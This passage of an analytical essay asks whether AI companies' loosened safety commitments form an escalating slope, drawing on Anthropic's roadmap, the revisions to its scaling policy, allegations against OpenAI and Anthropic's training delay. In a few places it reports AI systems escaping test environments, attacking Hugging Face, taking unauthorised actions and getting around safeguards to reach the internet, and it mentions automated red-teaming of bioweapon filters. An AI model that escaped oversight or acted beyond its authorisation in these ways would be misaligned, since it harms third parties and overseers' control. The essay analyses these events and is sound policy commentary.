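| Build a way to check which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Prototype finished by then | On time |
| Check systematically that training follows Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then withdrawn on 19 October | Missed in part |
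| Beat human testers at getting past the safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 | 87 days early |

Judging by these dates, Anthropic finished three of the eight before the original deadline and one on the day. It may have finished two others a few days late, but the archive doesn't show exactly when. It postponed one by four and a half months and withdrew another that it had only partly met.

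Anthropic runs bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding ways around the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. It built an automated system to do the same job and compared the two on eight questions and three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. However, Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result itself. Its stated goal had also covered chemical weapons, but it reported only the biological results.

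Anthropic said it postponed the security study because its priorities had changed. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the people involved to a broader programme of security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It had also begun to doubt that isolated computer networks, one of the measures in the study, would be practical within a year or two. By September, it had built prototypes and listed the controls it would need, but had done little on physical security. It now plans to run some of its models in isolated environments, so the study seems to have led to changes despite the delay.

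Anthropic's clearest shortfall was on its goal for Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. The company had promised to check a representative sample of its training data against the constitution. It did so at first, but stopped doing it routinely after finding nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It also acknowledged that it had tested its arguments for the models' safety less extensively than intended. It then withdrew the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. It had originally had high confidence in some parts of the goal and only moderate confidence in others, so a partial failure wasn't a great surprise.

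Anthropic had already changed this goal in July. It had originally promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. The 90 days now start when it begins using a model trained on the changed version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it gives the company more time whenever training takes a while. Anthropic retained the 90-day commitment when it withdrew the rest of the goal.

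In its current Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) lists five goals, none of which was due before 5 December 2026.

| Open goal | Promised date |
|---|---|
| Propose how governments can support independent evaluators inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| Investigate cyberattacks automatically, with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to check them | 1 January 2027 |
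| Propose ways for governments to control the pace of AI, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
| Complete most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

Alignment is the only one of the Roadmap's four main areas with no dated goal of its own, though the central records should also help Anthropic notice worrying behaviour by its models.

Anthropic had expected to finish most of the Roadmap's original goals by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. It declared that it had met its threshold for that acceleration in November 2026, before the central records and automated investigations were due.

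## Whether the AI record is an escalation

Someone who applies the accounting story to AI developers might argue that each change Anthropic made to its safety commitments made the next one easier. The company finished a round of tests three days late, then doubled the time it allowed itself. It narrowed a security standard in the same month it first had to meet it, and later gave up its commitment to pause. On this view, we should expect worse, such as a company releasing a model it knows is dangerous and lying about the risk.

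The AI record counts as an escalation only if it passes the same four tests as a series of misstatements. The changes must be comparable on one scale, they must become more severe over time, and earlier ones must have made later ones necessary or easier. Escalation must also explain the record better than a stable tendency to drop burdensome promises or growing pressure from competitors.

### Measuring severity

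Accounting misstatements can be compared in dollars, but a late test, a reworded threshold and a dropped commitment to pause have no common unit. Days of delay could measure the lapse with xAI's framework but not Anthropic's redefinition of a threshold. Counting loosened duties would give a 30-day allowance in a report the same weight as the end of the pause commitment. People care about the added risk, but nobody can measure it reliably.

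Changes can also be measured, more roughly, by how much each one lets a company do that it had promised not to do. By this measure, Anthropic's record goes up and down. It made a large concession in October 2024, when it widened its exception for reckless rivals, and its loosenings in 2025 were narrower. The largest concession was ending the pause commitment in February 2026. The four revisions after that were small and included some tightening. The record looks like an escalation only if the revisions between February and July 2026 are left out.

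This scale also mixes promises with conduct. Anthropic's late testing was conduct, while ending the pause commitment changed what the company may do in a situation that it said had not yet arisen.

The harm from AI models got worse in 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that year. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. But companies find more incidents when they look harder, so the count partly reflects how hard they looked. The models also acted without human intervention, whereas a manager who misstates earnings decides to do so.

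### Whether postponed safeguards pile up

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent of a reversal is a safeguard that it puts off.

Suppose a developer's models need 10 more points of protection every six months, on an imaginary scale, and its safety team can normally add 10. For the first six months, the developer moves the team to a product launch, so the team adds nothing. The table shows how far protection then falls short.

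| Situation | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team works faster and catches up | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| The team returns to its normal pace | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Normal pace, but models need 10 more points, then 20, then 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| The same faster models, with no work postponed | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Anthropic's study of extreme security measures resembles the top row, since the company mostly finished it 138 days after the original deadline. The third row is more worrying, and some evidence supports it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Chris Painter of METR had already warned in response to the February rewrite that methods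 for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up.

But the postponement accounts for only 10 of the 40 points in the third row. The other 30 would be missing anyway, because the models improved faster than the team could work. In accounting, by contrast, reversals make overstatements grow even when earnings miss the target by the same amount every year.

A developer can also withdraw a commitment it is about to miss, and then it has nothing to cover up. Managers who overstate earnings can't do this, because the overstatement will reverse whatever they announce.

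Anthropic's old commitment to pause gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, which was more like the temptation managers face. If the company had falsely found that one model was below the threshold, it would have needed a bolder false finding for each more capable model. Nobody has shown that Anthropic made such a finding, and it removed much of the incentive when it dropped the commitment.

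### Whether one change eased the next

The best evidence of a slippery slope in Anthropic's record is that its exception for reckless rivals probably made it easier to end the pause commitment. Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics about losing the commitment, partly because the exception had always made it conditional. The earlier loosening therefore made the later one easier to defend, at least to these two outside experts.

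The timing fits a gradual slide less well. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom thezvi quotes, recalled that staff had access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, so the revisions of March and May 2025 can't have started Anthropic on that course. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, and Thomas thought Karnofsky's view of them had been consistent from the beginning. Karnofsky's standards therefore don't seem to have slipped gradually.

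Rob Bensinger, another critic in the same post, compared AI developers with people involved in a fraud. He thought he would have predicted Anthropic's and OpenAI's behaviour better if he had assumed that many people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, resembled the circle around Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried supported the movement, and a jury convicted him of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Bensinger was referring to people prone to rationalising broken promises. Such rationalising is moral disengagement, but people prone to it from the start have a stable disposition and don't need small steps to get there.

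Painter was more concerned about observers. He feared that without clear thresholds there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. An auditor who compares each reserve only with last year's has the same problem. However, Painter meant danger from the models, not developers' dishonesty. Observers did notice the February rewrite, which *Time* reported as the end of Anthropic's central safety pledge.

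### Changing a rule in public

Managers can deceive investors with a misstatement only while investors don't know about it. If the furniture maker announced that it was setting a smaller reserve and explained why, the decision might be bad, but investors could allow for it. Similarly, AI developers publish most of their revisions, often with a list of changes.

Anthropic was also free to withdraw its commitment. No law had required it to promise a pause in 2023, whereas public companies must follow accounting rules.

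Critics can reply that weakening a rule avoids a breach without reducing the risk. If Anthropic hasn't protected a model against foreign spies, the model is equally easy to steal whether the company breaks version 2.2 by using it or complies with version 3.0 by publishing its reasons. The number of breaches would therefore fall as the rules got weaker, so measuring the risk requires looking at the safeguards in place.

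Similarly, a company that persuades analysts to lower their forecast has less reason to fake its profits, but its business is no better. thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he thought showed more integrity than quietly breaking the commitment later. He still thought Anthropic should lose trust for breaking the promise, even if doing so was right.

California's AI safety law now requires companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. It also bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance, according to an earlier Fortune (2026) report. The law should encourage honesty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

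Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for meeting its legal obligations, according to Williams and Freund. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints appear in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called that document weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and said it had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, Anthropic could break the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law.

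### Alleged breaches at OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune reported that the framework requires special safeguards for such models against acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

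OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report published with the model, which gave the requirement a narrower scope. The dispute is hard to settle from outside because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided whether it had complied. Even if OpenAI had always intended the narrower scope, it explained that limit just when the requirement might have applied.

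In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, which should be easier to check. It said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments for its latest models, including for loss of control, but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If both allegations are true, OpenAI first left out safeguards and later left out documents, which would be a repeated failure but not obviously a worsening one.

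California's attorney general made a more serious allegation in November, in a lawsuit over the July attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but used a flawed testing environment without proper oversight. Such a false assurance would be much closer to a misstatement than a published revision is.

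The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. If staff saw the signs and let the tests continue, they tolerated a small problem before a large one, but if they missed the signs, the failure is more like the clerk's lost page of overdue accounts.

The Midas Project complained about missing safeguards against models going rogue five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But the complaint was about a released model, and experimental models carried out the attack. To connect the two, an investigator would have to show that OpenAI's decision in February affected how it monitored its experiments.

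### Broken promises

Critics such as thezvi think AI companies make safety promises when the promises are easy to keep and drop them when they become hard to keep, which would explain the record without a slippery slope.

In 2022, Anthropic employees told Ruben Bloom that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later built some of the most capable models. Bloom was then told to trust the Responsible Scaling Policy instead, which in his view "has caved" too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that this policy would stop the company from giving in to later temptation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, could think of only one case in which an AI company had kept a promise of expensive safety measures.

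Some critics made a similar case before the February rewrite. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, includes Mikhail Samin's November 2025 argument that Anthropic's leaders held contradictory positions that "consistently shift in OpenAI's direction". Because it predates the rewrite, his argument is better evidence than one made afterwards.

This explanation fits the end of the pause commitment well. If it is right, small lapses can warn of larger ones without causing them. But looking only at broken promises exaggerates how often companies break them, just as reading only enforcement files exaggerates how often optimism leads to fraud. It also leaves out commitments that were kept, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which took the company a lot of effort.

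Mowshowitz describes a similar argument between Amodei and Calvin in October 2026. Calvin listed nine things he thought Anthropic had done wrong. Only two concerned its safety policies, and four were business decisions, such as $500 billion of deals for computing power. Amodei responded with a list of costly choices, including strict biological filters, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Both men chose their own examples, so a fairer test would start with every promise Anthropic has made and count how many it kept once they became expensive.

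### Learning which rules work

Anthropic's defenders believe the company discovered that some of its rules were bad. Thomas felt "something like mourning" for the first version of the policy, but thought its precise thresholds and fixed safeguards led to poor priorities and distorted incentives. He also argued that companies test rules voluntarily so that governments don't write bad ones into law. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, admitted that the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be.

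Learning explains Anthropic's stricter rules better than a slippery slope does. A company whose standards were simply slipping would have little reason to introduce Risk Reports or let its trustees demand outside reviews. Learning is a less convincing explanation for why the lessons so often relieved Anthropic of a burdensome requirement it would soon have had to meet.

Thomas accepted part of the criticism, saying that the first version and many employees' statements had given "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 does, and that this showed poor judgement. Anthropic may have been right to drop a bad rule and still have benefited from people's trust in that rule.

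### Competition or a single break

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the February change by saying he didn't think it made sense for Anthropic to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

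Within about seven months, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all made some safeguards depend on their rivals. Competition would explain this, but a gradual decline in one company's standards would not. The companies may also have copied one another, which is hard to separate from competition.

One objection is that Anthropic was arguably in the lead when it dropped its pause commitment, so it was the developer best placed to keep it. But Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader could soon fall behind. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can ever be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

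There may also have been no slope, only one large change in February 2026. thezvi wrote that Anthropic's experiment in restricting itself was "over", and liked another commentator's description of a company that had stopped pretending it would pause alone. Players in the bribery experiments also took the serious step more often when they could take it at once. However, those players thought the larger bribe was worse, while Anthropic's leaders defend their decision. The October 2024 exception also counts against a single large change, because it had already taken Anthropic part of the way.

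### The training delay of November 2026

If Anthropic were on a slippery slope, its conduct should have got worse after it gave itself more freedom. In some ways, it became more cautious. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had separately limited its own use of a new model while it strengthened monitoring.

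Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. This makes it better evidence of caution than the pauses around the beginning of September, which followed incidents after which many companies would pause. Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after its models had taken unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also delayed training after one of its models got around safeguards to reach the internet. Fortune (2026) quoted a commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who hoped that next time developers would pause "proactively".

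The significance of the November delay is disputed. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because competitors are so close. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research would continue. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expected this to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI progress accelerated.

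Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, although they may have risen for other reasons.

The delay is evidence against the view that AI companies never make sacrifices for safety. In April, thezvi promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period "in a way that is importantly costly". Six weeks without pretraining, while other research continues, may not meet that standard. It falls further short of the standard in So8res (2026), *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, which holds that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence must do everything possible to change the dangerous circumstances.

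Anthropic's leaders also chose this delay when they thought it was a good idea, so it doesn't show whether they would keep an old promise they disagreed with. The chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That leaves the decision with Anthropic, as version 3.0 mostly does.

### What future conduct would show

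More than one explanation may be true, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | A developer lies to hide a missing safeguard, then needs a bigger lie for the next model | It reports the next shortfall openly and fixes it |
| Disposition to drop costly promises | Duties disappear shortly before they become expensive, whatever rivals do | It keeps an expensive promise after a rival has broken a similar one |
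| Learning | It tightens rules as readily as it loosens them, well before a model reaches a limit | It keeps loosening rules at the last minute without new evidence |
| Competition | Loosening follows rivals' advances and stops once the law binds everyone | Loosening continues under a law that binds everyone equally |
| One abrupt change | No later loosening is nearly as large as the one in February 2026 | Anthropic gives up the ASL-3 protections it promised to keep |

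An early test will come in January 2027, when Anthropic is due to begin the delayed pretraining. Amodei has said that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it does so while OpenAI and Google press ahead, it will be harder to argue that Anthropic always gives way to cost or competition. If it starts on time, outsiders will need to see what it achieved during the delay. If it achieved little, the decision to start could reflect either a tendency to drop costly promises or competitive pressure, and we could not tell which.
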